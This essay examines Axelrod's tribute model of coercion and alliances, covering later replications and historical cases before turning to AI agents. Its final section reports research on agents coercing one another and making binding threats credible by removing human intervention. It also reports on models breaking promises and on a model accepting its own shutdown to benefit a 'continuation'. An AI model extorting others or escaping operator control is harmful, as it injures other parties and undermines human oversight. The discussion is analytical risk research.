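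About six out of seven wars on the grid were also between actors who were at least 50% committed to each other. Axelrod mentions civil wars but gives no numbers, so we can't tell whether the five original populations were similar. A high share is partly to be expected, since an actor surrounded by its own coalition has few other targets within reach. Still, the record of wars on the grid, on its own, gives more evidence of quarrels within coalitions than of a common policy toward outsiders.

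### Which of the model's numbers matter most?

Minta Gómez also varied the harvest, the size of the tribute and the damage done by war. The full grid model was too slow for this, because a demander must work out the possible coalitions around every target. So he used a simpler version that draws one target at random, with nearer actors more likely, and drops the contiguity rule. He ran each setting 20 times.

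The size of the harvest had the clearest effect. With no harvest, one or two actors ended up with everything. A large harvest made wealth much more equal, and commitments changed little. When the tribute was higher, it took a larger harvest to produce the same equality.

Faster recovery from paying tribute helps explain this. An actor that pays 250 units recovers them in three years at a harvest of 100, compared with 13 years at Axelrod's standard harvest of 20. Large harvests also make extortion less important to the extortioner. With 33 turns a year among 100 actors, a demander can average at most 82.5 units a year in tribute, about four times the standard harvest. In the maps of harvest against war damage, commitments fluctuated most when the harvest was below about 90, which is roughly where an actor's own production overtakes the most it can extort. Axelrod's harvest of 20 is well inside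 the unequal and unstable region.

The amount of damage war did made little difference to inequality, except when war did no damage at all. In that case every target fought, so nobody paid tribute, commitments didn't develop and wealth stayed relatively equal.

These maps show how unequal the actors were and how much their commitments fluctuated, but not whether the actors formed clusters, which is the result that matters most here. A population with a Gini index of 0.8 could contain two solid blocs or none.

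### What if the alliances are already there?

*Countries as Agents in a Global-Scale Computational Model* (Walbert, Caton and Norgaard, 2018) starts with real alliances instead of trying to generate them in the simulation. Its actors are countries, linked by the defence pacts that existed in 1945, 1960, 1980 or 2007. A country's steel output represents its wealth, and the strength of an alliance depends on how long the pact had lasted. In each simulated year, 23 countries get a chance to make a demand. That number is roughly the average number of international disputes recorded for those four years.

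A later study varied the tribute from 10% to 100% of the target's wealth, and also varied how reliably governments act on their own calculations, which it calls democratic efficiency. It tested ten values of each and ran every combination 100 times, making 10,000 runs for each starting year. Axelrod ran the model five times in total.

Most runs began with many wars and then settled down, after which wealth grew at the rate built into the model. Axelrod's populations usually didn't settle, even in his longest runs.

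Walbert and colleagues think the difference is probably due to their fixed alliances. In Axelrod's model, each war changes the commitments, so a balance that has kept the peace for centuries can still break down. In their model, the same allies always offer a target the same share of their wealth. Once the countries have settled who can extort from whom, no new alliance forms to upset the hierarchy.

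This is plausible, but another of their changes could produce the same result. When one country pays another, the two never target each other again, so each payment reduces the number of possible disputes for the rest of the run. In Axelrod's model, by contrast, an actor that has paid can face another demand the same year.

Other changes complicate the comparison further:

- An attacker gets no help from allies, and no country threatens its own allies.
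- An ally that defends a target loses everything it contributes, instead of a share of the damage.
- Tribute is a percentage of the target's wealth, with no cap at 250 units.

The last of these has a large effect on war. A target fights if the tribute would cost it more than a quarter of the attacker's wealth. At a tribute rate of 25% or less, a target that is poorer than its attacker can never be in that position, so it always pays if its government follows the calculation. This helps to explain why Walbert and colleagues found that low tribute rates generally led to fewer wars and greater total wealth. (The pattern partly reversed near 100% in the runs for 1945 and 2007, when one country was so much richer than the others that nobody could resist it for long.)

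Someone could test the explanation that fixed alliances stop large wars by running Axelrod's own model for 100 years, then freezing the commitments and changing nothing else. If the large wars then stopped, the explanation would probably be right.

Axelrod could test only small differences in starting wealth, but the study uses countries, which differ far more than his actors did. In these runs, the countries that began rich had a large advantage and tended to end richest, though a strong enough alliance could cancel that advantage. In 1945, for instance, the United States could expand at every setting because no strong alliance opposed it. In 1980, an alliance between the United States and Japan could stop the Soviet Union, which had the largest steel output.

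### What would count as a replication?

None of this is a close check of Axelrod's original result. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, define replication as building a new program from the description of an existing model. The replication succeeds if the new program's output is similar enough to the old one's, and how similar it must be depends on the standard used.

Axelrod helped to set those standards in *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996), which distinguished three levels of equivalence. Two programs are numerically identical if they produce exactly the same figures, which no one expects when the models involve chance. They are distributionally equivalent if their results over many runs are statistically indistinguishable. Relational equivalence, the weakest level, requires only that the results show the same pattern, such as total wealth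 falling as tribute rises.

"Aligning Simulation Models" describes an attempt to rebuild another of Axelrod's models, in which villages copy cultural traits from their neighbours, inside a much larger simulation called Sugarscape. The two versions matched in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the twelfth, the original averaged about 16 distinct cultural regions and the rebuilt version about nine. The order of turns caused the mismatch. Sugarscape worked through a shuffled list, so every village acted once before any acted twice, while Axelrod's program picked a village at random each time. The researchers had noticed this difference in turn order at the start and thought it too small to matter.

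The tribute model has the same problem. A programmer who gave three different actors a turn each year would be following Axelrod's text but running a different model from his.

Even very simple models are hard to copy. Wilensky and Rand describe an attempt to replicate Axelrod and Ross Hammond's model of agents that favour their own group. The model's rules take up only a few paragraphs, but the first version of the replication matched the original on just one of three measures. Its agents cooperated 80% of the time, compared with 74% in the original, and 69% of them had the strategy of helping only their own group, compared with 76%.

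Axtell and colleagues also point out a flaw in the usual statistical test, which counts two models as equivalent when it finds no significant difference between them. With fewer runs, the test is less likely to find a difference, so a small sample makes a replication look better. With five published histories to compare against, a badly wrong version of the tribute model could pass. A serious replication would need hundreds of new runs of Axelrod's own program. Axelrod put the program online, but someone would have to restore the standard settings first.

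There is some reason to think the tribute model's results could change under different rules. In *Appearances can be deceiving*, Galán and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's 1986 model of how social norms arise, which he had also run five times. They could get the opposite results by running it for longer, slightly changing some of the numbers, or replacing some arbitrary assumptions. The tribute model is a different model and doesn't necessarily have the same problems, but it also has arbitrary numbers and a small sample, and its most dramatic event came after more than 900 years.

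### Which findings have held up?

Ortiz's 100 runs come closest to replicating Axelrod's model on the original ring, and they match his results only in broad pattern. The other two studies changed so much that agreement with Axelrod is more informative than disagreement. A pattern that still appears with a new map and ten times as many actors is probably not an artifact of the ring, but if a pattern disappears, any of several changes could be responsible.

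| Axelrod's finding | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| A few actors hold most of the wealth | Ortiz found the same on the ring, and Minta Gómez on the grid |
| Large wars can return late in a run | The same on the grid, but most runs by Walbert and colleagues settled down |
| Two clusters form | The same in the one grid population that Minta Gómez mapped |
| Clusters are stable | Members changed coalitions on the grid |
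| One actor dominates if everyone can reach everyone | No lasting leader among 100 actors |
| Starting wealth doesn't predict success | It does help when countries start very unequal |
| Members don't fight their leader | None of the three studies reports a test |
| Cautious demanders do better | None of the three studies reports a test |

The biggest gap in the testing concerns the commitment rules. Minta Gómez left them unchanged for simplicity, and Walbert and colleagues replaced them with pacts that never change. Axelrod varied who could form commitments and their starting levels, but he doesn't report varying the ten-point step or letting commitments weaken over time.

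The results could change a great deal if commitments faded over time. Population 2 had no wars after year 200. If every commitment fell by one point a year unless renewed, the bonds that its members had formed by fighting together would be gone by year 300. Only tribute could then hold its clusters together, and tribute mostly ties the weaker members to the leader rather than to one another.

The two tribute rules matter even more, because the first commitment in a standard run has to come from a payment. Without these rules, all ten actors would still be on their own after 1,000 years.

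## Does coercion create loyalty among real states?

Coerced states have sometimes been loyal, but it seems that paying tribute was seldom the reason. Axelrod offers no evidence for his assumption that tribute commits payer and receiver to each other, and his only example is the Latin American states that took part in the Second World War after Pearl Harbor.

### Does tribute bind the payer?

The Latin American example is stronger than it first looks. Nine Central American and Caribbean states declared war on Japan within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor. American marines had occupied three of them (Haiti, Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic) within the previous 20 years, and American officials had run their customs houses to make sure foreign creditors were paid. So some of the most heavily coerced states in the region were among the quickest to follow the United States into war.

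But the occupations had also changed who governed. Anastasio Somoza in Nicaragua and Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic both rose through national guards the Americans created, and both wanted American backing. Elsewhere, Washington relied more on buying support than on extorting it. Brazil, which sent about 25,000 soldiers to Italy, received most of the US military aid to the region. This aid went from patron to client, the opposite direction from tribute.

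Athens provides a longer test. In 478 BC it began to lead a league of Greek cities against Persia. Members supplied ships or an annual payment, and many came to prefer paying. Thucydides, the Athenian historian who is our main source, observed that the money built up the Athenian navy and that the cities that had paid it were therefore unprepared for war when they revolted. Naxos tried to leave in about 470 BC, and Athens besieged it and ended its independence. Others revolted over the following decades. Then in 413 BC Athens lost an enormous expedition in Sicily, and within two years Miletus, Rhodes and many other tributaries had gone over to Sparta.

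Under the model's rules, ten payments are enough to make an actor 100% committed to its extorter, so cities that had paid Athens for decades should have been its most reliable allies.

The fall of the Aztec empire is a less clear-cut example. The Totonacs of Cempoala, who paid tribute to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, allied with Hernán Cortés soon after he landed in 1519. His most important allies, the Tlaxcalans, were an independent people whom the Aztecs had surrounded, not tributaries as people often describe them, and they fought Cortés before they joined him. Texcoco, which was a partner in the empire and took a share of its tribute, split when a prince who had lost a struggle for the throne sided with the Spanish.

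Some tributaries did stay loyal. Tenochtitlan conquered its neighbour Tlatelolco in 1473 and made it pay tribute, yet Tlatelolco's warriors fought beside Tenochtitlan's until the siege ended in 1521. The two cities shared an island, so the siege threatened both. Samos revolted against Athens in 440 BC and lost, but its democrats later overthrew the local aristocrats with Athenian support. Samos then held out for Athens even after the last Athenian fleet was gone. A Spartan victory would probably have brought the democrats' enemies back.

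Samos and Somoza's Nicaragua seem to differ from Miletus and the Totonacs because the people in power there needed the stronger state to keep their position. The defectors mostly waited until somebody else could protect them from reprisals. The Totonacs had no such protector before Cortés, and Miletus had none until Athens was weak and Sparta could send ships. I wouldn't put much weight on a pattern from a handful of famous cases, but it suggests that years of quiet payment are weak evidence of loyalty. States may have kept paying only because revolt looked hopeless.

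### Does it bind the receiver?

The evidence that receiving tribute creates loyalty to the payer is no stronger. In 994 the English king Æthelred paid two Viking leaders, Olaf Tryggvason and Sweyn Forkbeard, to stop attacking his kingdom. According to the *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, Olaf promised never to return as an enemy and kept his word. Sweyn came back several times and conquered England in 1013. A third leader, Thorkell, entered Æthelred's service after a payment in 1012 and helped defend London the next year. But Æthelred had agreed to maintain Thorkell's men in return for their help, which makes this a contract for military service.

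Threats can also destroy an existing friendship. Trager argues in *Long Term Consequences of Aggressive Diplomacy* that, under some conditions, a state that faces a threat to one of its key objectives becomes less likely to help the threatener later. It also becomes more likely to join the threatener's opponents in future wars, change its alliances and look for ways to drain the threatener's resources.

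Russia and Austria fit this description well. In 1849 a Russian army helped Austria crush a revolt in Hungary. Five years later, during the Crimean War, Austria threatened to fight Russia unless it withdrew from Moldavia and Wallachia, in what is now Romania. Russia withdrew, then stood aside while Austria lost wars in 1859 and 1866. In the tribute model, the threat would not have reduced the two states' commitment to each other, because they hadn't fought.

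### Do targets give in when giving in is cheaper?

In the model, targets pay tribute whenever fighting would cost them at least as much. Fighting would cost them more when the demander's side is stronger, so stronger demanders should succeed more often.

The historical record appears to show the opposite. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) catalogs 210 episodes in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened force if it didn't. Such threats are called compellent, whereas deterrent threats try to stop a state from doing something. The target complied fully in 87 episodes (41%).

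| Challenger | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Mobilised troops or otherwise demonstrated force | 162 | 50% |
| Made no demonstration | 48 | 13% |

The model rules out threats by the weaker side altogether, yet the 47 challengers that spent less had the higher success rate. (Some may have been stronger once we count their allies, which military spending doesn't capture.)

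These are raw comparisons, as Sechser stresses, and they don't show that strength makes a threat less effective. A weaker state probably makes threats only when it has good reason to expect success, and strong states may ask for more. Sechser left out unspoken threats to be sure both sides understood the demand, but a very powerful state may get much of what it wants without saying anything.

The demands also differ from the model's. Territory was at issue in 123 episodes, while only 15 involved reparations, the category closest to tribute.

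American evidence supports the same conclusion, though the cases are few. Cebul cites a 2003 study in which Robert Art and Patrick Cronin examined 15 prominent US attempts to coerce other states. They found no complete successes and more outright failures than qualified successes.

### Why would a weak state refuse a strong one?

In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser answers with a game in which the target must consider the next demand as well as the current one. The target owns a good worth 1, and the coercer demands a share x of it. If the target refuses, they fight over the whole good. The coercer wins with probability p, and war reduces the target's payoff by c whoever wins.

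A target that yields keeps 1 − x. A target that fights can expect 1 − p − c. So if there will never be another demand, it yields whenever

x ≤ p + c

So far this is much like the model's rule. Sechser then adds two complications. Some targets are tough, meaning that war costs them less, and the coercer can't tell which kind it faces. There may also be a second dispute later, whose present value to both sides is δ. If a weak target gives in to a high demand, it reveals that it is weak, and the coercer will press it as hard as possible next time. If it fights, the coercer takes it for a tough one and asks for less. A weak target will therefore yield only if

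x ≤ p + c(weak) − δ × [c(weak) − c(tough)]

As an invented example, suppose the coercer has a 50% chance of winning, war costs a weak target 0.3 and a tough one 0.1, and δ is 0.8. In a single dispute, a weak target would give up as much as 0.8. If it expects a second dispute, it refuses any demand above 0.64. It would therefore fight over a demand of 0.7, which it would have accepted if it were sure there wouldn't be another dispute.

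The game also gives a reason why strong coercers fail more often. The coercer can make a modest demand that any target would accept, or a high one that only weak targets would accept. A strong coercer has a lower cost of war, so it can more easily risk the high demand. If its cost of war falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the example, the chance that its first threat fails rises from about 6% to 12.5%, assuming every probability of facing a tough target was equally likely before the dispute. It still does better on average, because the high demands gain more when they succeed.

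In an earlier paper, *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argued that strong challengers tend to underestimate how much giving in would hurt a target's reputation, so they don't reduce their demands or offer enough in return. On that account, the failures are mistakes rather than the reasonable risks they are in the later game. We can't determine which explanation is right from the success rates alone.

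His main example in both works is Finland. In autumn 1939, Stalin demanded islands, a naval base and a change to the border near Leningrad. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, but Finland ceded more territory than Stalin had demanded. Finland should have accepted Stalin's demands, according to the model's arithmetic.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania received Soviet demands at about the same time as Finland and agreed to let in Soviet troops. The Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer, while Finland kept its independence. We can't know what would have happened to Finland if it had given in, but its fear of further demands was reasonable. In *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, Sechser drew a parallel with Ukraine, where Russia's threats also failed before it invaded.

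If fear of the next demand is the problem, a coercer should do better when it can convincingly promise to stop. Demanders in Axelrod's model can't make such a promise, but the 2018 study with real alliance data in effect included one by ruling out further demands after a payment.

### Do commitments drag strong states into wars?

Axelrod compared the ruined leader in his first population to two powers from Paul Kennedy's 1987 book *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*: the Habsburgs in the seventeenth century and Britain in the nineteenth and twentieth. Kennedy's argument is mainly economic. Over the long run, a state's military power depends on how productive it is compared with its rivals. A leading power acquires interests and obligations all over the world while it is ahead, and must keep defending them after others begin to catch up. It then spends more on its armed forces, leaves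 less for investment, and falls further behind. Kennedy called the gap between its obligations and its means "imperial overstretch".

The tribute model includes very little of this. Every actor gets the same harvest, nobody invests, and an army costs nothing in peacetime. The leader's decline comes entirely from its clients' wars, so the simulation is a weak test of Kennedy's thesis. The thesis is also disputed, and Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, notes that Sebastian Rosato and Michael O'Brien reject the diagnosis of overstretch in several of the historical cases and for the United States today.

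The simulation's outcome is closer to entrapment, in which an ally pulls a state into a war over interests the state doesn't fully share. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) paired entrapment with the opposite danger, abandonment. A state that backs its ally firmly is less likely to lose it, but the ally may become more aggressive because it expects help. Holding back has the reverse effect. Before 1914, for instance, British foreign secretary Edward Grey recognised that closer ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany, but he feared losing both partners if he loosened those ties.

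Snyder thought the dilemma was worse when there were several great powers, as in 1914, than when there were two. A superpower depends less on any one ally, so it can restrain its allies more easily. States usually restrain an ally by threatening to withhold support. A vague commitment makes that threat more believable, but a firm one deters enemies better. None of this is possible in the model, where commitments are exact and automatic.

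Clients can still exploit a vague commitment. *How to entrap your protector* argues that entrapment works best when the arrangement is informal, leaving no clear point at which the protector may stop, and when the client's allegiance would help the protector against other powerful states. The paper's example is the Ottoman Empire, which drew Britain into the crisis before the Crimean War.

### How often has this happened to the United States?

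The United States has signed defence pacts with more than 60 countries since the Second World War, so it ought to be very exposed to entanglement. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined every American military conflict from 1948, when he counts the country as forming its first peacetime alliance, to 2010. There were 188 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force. He asked whether an alliance had led the United States to depart from its national interest.

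He found only five possible episodes, which account for 18 of the disputes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, he argued, the United States had other reasons to act, limited its support, deterred others from escalating, or listened to allies who wanted it to do less. He also found at least four cases in which alliances kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the country restrained an ally or went back on a commitment. American governments protected themselves by writing loopholes into treaties and having many allies who wanted different things.

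Lind mainly objects to how Beckley defines the problem. American leaders fought in Vietnam partly because they thought Japan and the NATO allies would otherwise stop trusting them. The allies didn't want the war, so Beckley blamed American misjudgment. Lind argues that if a government treats its reputation with allies as a national interest and goes to war to protect it, the alliances helped cause the war. She adds that Beckley closely examined only the 18 suspicious disputes. In Korea, Berlin and Cuba, American officials also worried about their credibility with allies, but his list includes none of those cases.

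Lind points out that his sample also omits wars that an ally fought while the United States stayed out completely. Including them would probably have strengthened his case.

Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research for RAND in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* and took a position between the two. They concluded that concern for allies contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam, Libya and two Taiwan Strait crises, but was never the only cause. They also found that scholars had identified no war in which the United States fought for an ally that an American commitment had emboldened to take risks.

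That last finding fits poorly with Axelrod's model, in which overstretch can start when a patron's support emboldens a client to refuse a demand.

A possible recent case is Israel's attack on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, which The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025) argues drew the United States into war. The article is a commentary, and the United States had its own reasons to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Still, Israel has no formal defence treaty with the United States, so a study of treaty obligations could easily miss such a case.

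Beckley's count supports the view that entanglement is rare, but doesn't show that the danger is small. His five episodes include Vietnam, one of the most destructive wars the United States has fought. In Axelrod's first population, a short run of wars in a thousand years was enough to ruin the strongest actor.

### Which rules would fit this evidence better?

The simplest correction to the tribute rules would be to make payment reduce the payer's commitment to the receiver, and to let commitments fall below zero. Suppose actor 4 has paid actor 5 once, so its commitment to 5 is −10%. Actor 3, 4's neighbor on the other side, then grows richer than 5 and wants to demand tribute from it. Because 4's commitment to 3 is still zero, 4 prefers 3 and lets it through, whereas under Axelrod's rule it would have blocked the way. If 5 fights, 3 and 4 end up on the same side and become 10% committed to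 each other. Extortion could still create alliances, but they would tend to form against the extorter, much as the Totonacs joined Cortés.

The modeller could produce loyal tributaries as well by letting a payer's commitment rise when the receiver defends it. Samos suggests that loyalty also depends on who governs, which the model can't represent because its actors have no internal politics.

Sechser's work calls for targets that look ahead. If a target expects that giving in will bring e extra payments of 250 that it would otherwise avoid, and it is rich enough to make them, it should pay only when

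its wealth × the strength ratio ≥ 1,000 × (1 + e)

If e is 0.5, the threshold rises from 1,000 to 1,500. A target with 1,200 units, which always pays in the standard model, would fight a demander that was only slightly stronger. Wars would therefore involve richer targets and destroy more.

In the standard model, though, everyone already knows everyone's strength, so a refusal reveals nothing that would discourage later demands. For refusal to have that effect, each actor would need a cost of fighting that only it knows, and demanders would have to learn about that cost from past refusals. Demanders should also be able to choose how much to ask for, since both of Sechser's explanations for the failures of strong states depend on the size of the demand.

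Research on entrapment suggests letting allies refuse to join a war. In the earlier overstretch example, the war cost the patron far more than the payment at stake, so a patron that protected its clients only for future tribute would have stayed out.

If allies could stay out of costly wars, clusters would act together less reliably, which would weaken the best evidence that they are new political actors. But a leader that could stay out could also tell a client to pay the 250 in tribute or fight alone. This would give the leader some control over the cluster's foreign policy, which no leader has under Axelrod's rules.

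## Which of the model's conditions could hold among AI systems?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or buying a service, and carries them out with software tools. Nobody appears to have applied the tribute model to such agents, so matching its conditions to AI systems is an inference from the model's rules. Axelrod and colleagues address a broader question about AI in *Complexity and the global governance of AI* (2024), which recommends that global governance of AI work as an adaptive system for responding to harm.

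Whether the model's conditions could hold among AI systems often depends on the operator, the person or company that runs an agent. States in the model have no authority above them, while an operator can refill an agent's budget, restrict what it can access, or shut it down.

### What could an agent pay with?

Each actor in the model must have its own holdings of something it can hand over. For AI agents, this could be money, computing time or access to a system.

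Agents can already pay one another. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets one program pay another for a single request, such as a database query. Bank cards are poorly suited to such payments because of their fixed fees. In an example from *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a 30-cent fee would take nearly all of a 31-cent payment. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), agents can use the protocol without human approval. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) calls the amount of money moved so far negligible, though its figures cover only one version of the system on one blockchain (a shared public ledger of transactions).

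Experimenters usually give agents credits instead. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave each of five coding agents 1,000 credits to bid for time on the only machine where they could run programs. In one variation, a single agent started with 500 more than the others. With the language model GLM-5.3, this agent won first place in the queue in 45% of rounds while it had more than two thirds of its budget. Once it had less than a third, it won first place in 11% of rounds, below the 20% that five equal agents would average.

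The rich agent had spent its advantage. A successful demand in the tribute model makes the demander richer and its next threat stronger, but a successful bid makes the bidder poorer. (With some other language models, the advantage lasted longer.)

Money also isn't the same as strength for AI agents. An agent with only ten credits can do a lot of damage if it controls a password or service that others need, while a rich agent without such control may be unable to threaten anyone. Collecting tribute would make an agent better able to demand more, as it does in the model, only if the agent could use the money to buy the means of doing harm.

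### Would a threat be believable?

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI systems might coerce one another, for instance by hacking a system to limit its resources. They warn that this could become easy and common if the ability to attack grows faster than the ability to defend.

A threat is easy to believe when the attacker would lose little by carrying it out. In the tribute model, demanders lose wealth when they fight, but they always carry out their threats because the program forces them to. An AI agent could back down if its target refused. To make its threat credible, it would have to bind itself in advance, so that backing down was impossible or worse for it than attacking.

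Hammond and colleagues point out that agents that can bind themselves can make agreements that would otherwise fail for lack of trust, but can also extort more effectively. Ransomware, for example, would work better if victims could be certain of getting their data back after paying. Binding threats may also be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives operators a reason to remove human control. Hammond and colleagues compare this to the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders.

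Some of the necessary tools already exist for ordinary business. *TrustedARI* (2026) describes a contract in which a client locks up a deposit before an agent starts work, and neither side can withdraw it alone. A demander could perhaps adapt such a contract to forfeit its own deposit if it failed to punish a refusal. The contract would need a way to check that the punishment had happened, which seems much harder than checking a bill.

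Some evidence suggests that language models will accept a loss to harm someone else. In the experiment reported in *Outraged AI* (2025), a participant sees how someone has divided 30 points with another person, and can give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. *Outraged AI* concludes that language models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. But the experiment doesn't involve extortion, so we can't infer that the same models would carry out a threat against someone who refused to pay them.

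### Would targets give in?

In the model, a target pays when paying costs no more than fighting. An operator can give an AI agent a different rule, such as never giving in. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler rule.

In one example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can give his AI agent a surrogate goal by telling it to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob loses nothing if his agent refuses and she burns it.

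Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat, and checked whether an agent responded to both in the same way. A simple instruction worked poorly. Further training worked much better, and so did translating the surrogate threat into an ordinary one and then asking the model to respond to the translation without mentioning surrogate goals.

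Surrogate goals would change the tribute model considerably. In Axelrod's example of a fight between actors with 400 and 300 units, the richer actor would still lose 75 units but would do its target no real harm, so its lead would shrink from 100 to 25 instead of growing to 125. This depends on demanders believing that the target really cares about the surrogate, and on their choosing to threaten the surrogate rather than the target's real goals when both threats work equally well.

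Threats may also make AI agents more aggressive, whatever the costs. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 simulated games in which eight of the most capable AI models available played out American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. Coercive framing increased escalation in every model, though by different amounts. Escalation isn't the same as a target's refusal to pay, but this result is a reason to doubt that AI targets would calmly compare the cost of paying with the cost of fighting.

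### Do ties between agents grow and last?

Shared history seems to matter when agents can remember it. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, agents running GLM-5.3 took part in forming coalitions in 27% of negotiation rounds and returned favours in 18% when they had lasting memory, but did neither without it.

However, only the four newest large models of the eight that Kumar and colleagues tested showed much of this behaviour, and the ties often broke down into bidding wars. The researchers suspect that their design contributed, because the reports agents wrote after each task encouraged them to drop any strategy that hadn't completed it. Commitments in the tribute model never weaken in this way.

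In other experiments, models often responded little to what others had done. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish one another after contributing to a common fund. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. These were small models by current standards. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in a similar game, and only one reproduced the decline in contributions that usually occurs over the rounds when people play.

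The tribute model also assumes that actors keep their commitments, which AI systems may not do. In the model, an actor that joins a target's side with a 40% commitment always contributes 40% of its wealth. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises for their own benefit. But some of Kumar and colleagues' agents gave up a better place in the queue to keep an earlier deal, so whether AI systems keep their promises may depend on the model and the setting.

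Operators can also limit how much an agent spends on its commitments. If an agent has 10,000 credits but can spend only 500 without approval, it can contribute at most 5% of its wealth to a client's dispute, no matter how many disputes they have fought together. *Hardening x402* recommends spending limits for security, and they would also protect a rich agent from imperial overstretch.

### Who knows what, and who can reach whom?

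Every actor in the tribute model knows every other actor's wealth and commitments. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, each agent's current bid was public, but its remaining budget and deadline were private, and two agents could make a deal in private messages. An agent considering a threat wouldn't have known how much the target had or who had promised to help the target.

Payments on a blockchain are public, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same there as any other authorised transfer of the same kind. Observers can see that money moved, but not whether an agent sent it, let alone whether it paid for something or was tribute.

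Software allows a kind of foresight that governments lack. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent could run another agent's code on different inputs before dealing with it. A demander could test a threat on a copy of its target to see whether the copy paid. The copy would also need the target's memory and instructions. Nobody has yet studied the idea with agents in real strategic settings.

If this worked, it might prevent blocs from forming, because demanders could avoid every target that would fight, as the cautious actors do in one of Axelrod's variations.

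Reach is harder to translate to AI systems. Agents on an open network can message almost anyone, which resembles the version of the model without contiguity, but they can threaten only those that depend on something they control. Operators limit this further through permissions and isolated environments.

Something like contiguity can still arise. Suppose agent 7 relies on a database, and only agent 6 has the password. Agent 5 then needs agent 6's help to threaten agent 7 with the loss of its data, much as actor 5 in the model needs actor 6's support to reach actor 7.

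### An example with three agents

Suppose agent A runs the only software-testing service that agents B and C can use. If A cuts one of them off for a day, that agent loses work worth 100 credits, and A loses a fee of 40. A, B and C start with 600, 500 and 400 credits, and we can ignore their normal earnings.

A first demands 60 credits from B. Refusing would cost B 100, so B pays. A then makes the same demand of C, which pays for the same reason.

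When A demands another 60 from C, B offers to cover half of C's loss if C refuses. C would now lose only 50 by refusing, so it refuses, and A cuts it off for a day.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| B pays | 660 | 440 | 400 |
| C pays | 720 | 440 | 340 |
| B and C refuse together | 680 | 390 | 290 |

C is 10 credits better off than if it had paid. B has lost 50, so its offer makes sense only if the refusal is likely enough to protect it from later demands. If the refusal could prevent one demand of 60, B should help only if it thinks the chance of preventing it is above 83%. If the refusal could prevent two such demands, a chance above 42% is enough.

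C also has to trust B, which could save 50 credits by breaking its promise once A has cut C off. B could solve this by locking up the 50 credits before C refuses.

B's offer works like an alliance in the tribute model, where allies take part of the damage, so a target loses less by fighting. But under Axelrod's commitment rules, the two payments would have left B and C each 10% committed to A and not at all to each other, so B would have supported A against C.

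The model's rules could keep the new coalition going, though they can't explain why B helped in the first place. If we count the joint refusal as a war, B and C become 10% committed to each other and their commitments to A fall to zero, so B would side with C the next time.

A's wealth didn't matter either. A could have made the same threats with only 10 credits, but in the tribute model, that would have left it too weak to demand anything. If B and C found another testing service, A would lose its power over them at once, however much it had collected.

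### Could agents act together without coercion?

B and C might cooperate because they run the same language model or have the same instructions. Hammond and colleagues describe how this could work even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent facing a close copy of itself can reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so cooperating is the better bet. In the same way, B could take its own refusal as a sign that C will refuse too. (Copies might just as easily all give in.)

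Agents may also simply value what happens to other agents. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed experiments to separate this motive from expecting something in return. In a fictional environment, agents earned credits from tasks, paid 10 credits a round for upkeep, and faced shutdown if their balance fell below zero. They chose among packages that affected both their own credits and another agent's.

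OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued another agent's credits as highly as its own when that agent was described as its "continuation", as its "fork", or as having similar goals. It often accepted its own shutdown to get 10,000 extra credits for a continuation, but almost never did so for a fork, although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder conclude that self-interest alone can't explain the difference, since a continuation and a fork were equally useful to the model.

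Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost every other agent, even one built on a different model. Its generosity changed little when it was told that future partners would see its choices, so it probably wasn't trying to build a reputation. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour in such tests can change dramatically with the wording, so these results may not carry over to other settings.

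Concern for others would also affect whether a target pays tribute. Suppose a target with 400 units faces a demand for 250 from an actor with 500, and values each unit the demander has at w units of its own. Paying costs the target 250 × (1 − w). Fighting costs it 125 for its own losses, plus 100 × w for the demander's. The target fights in the standard model, where w is 0, but pays once w reaches about 0.36. If w is 1, paying costs it nothing, so the demander could get the money just by asking. But a demander that cared equally about the target would have no reason to ask unless it needed the money more.

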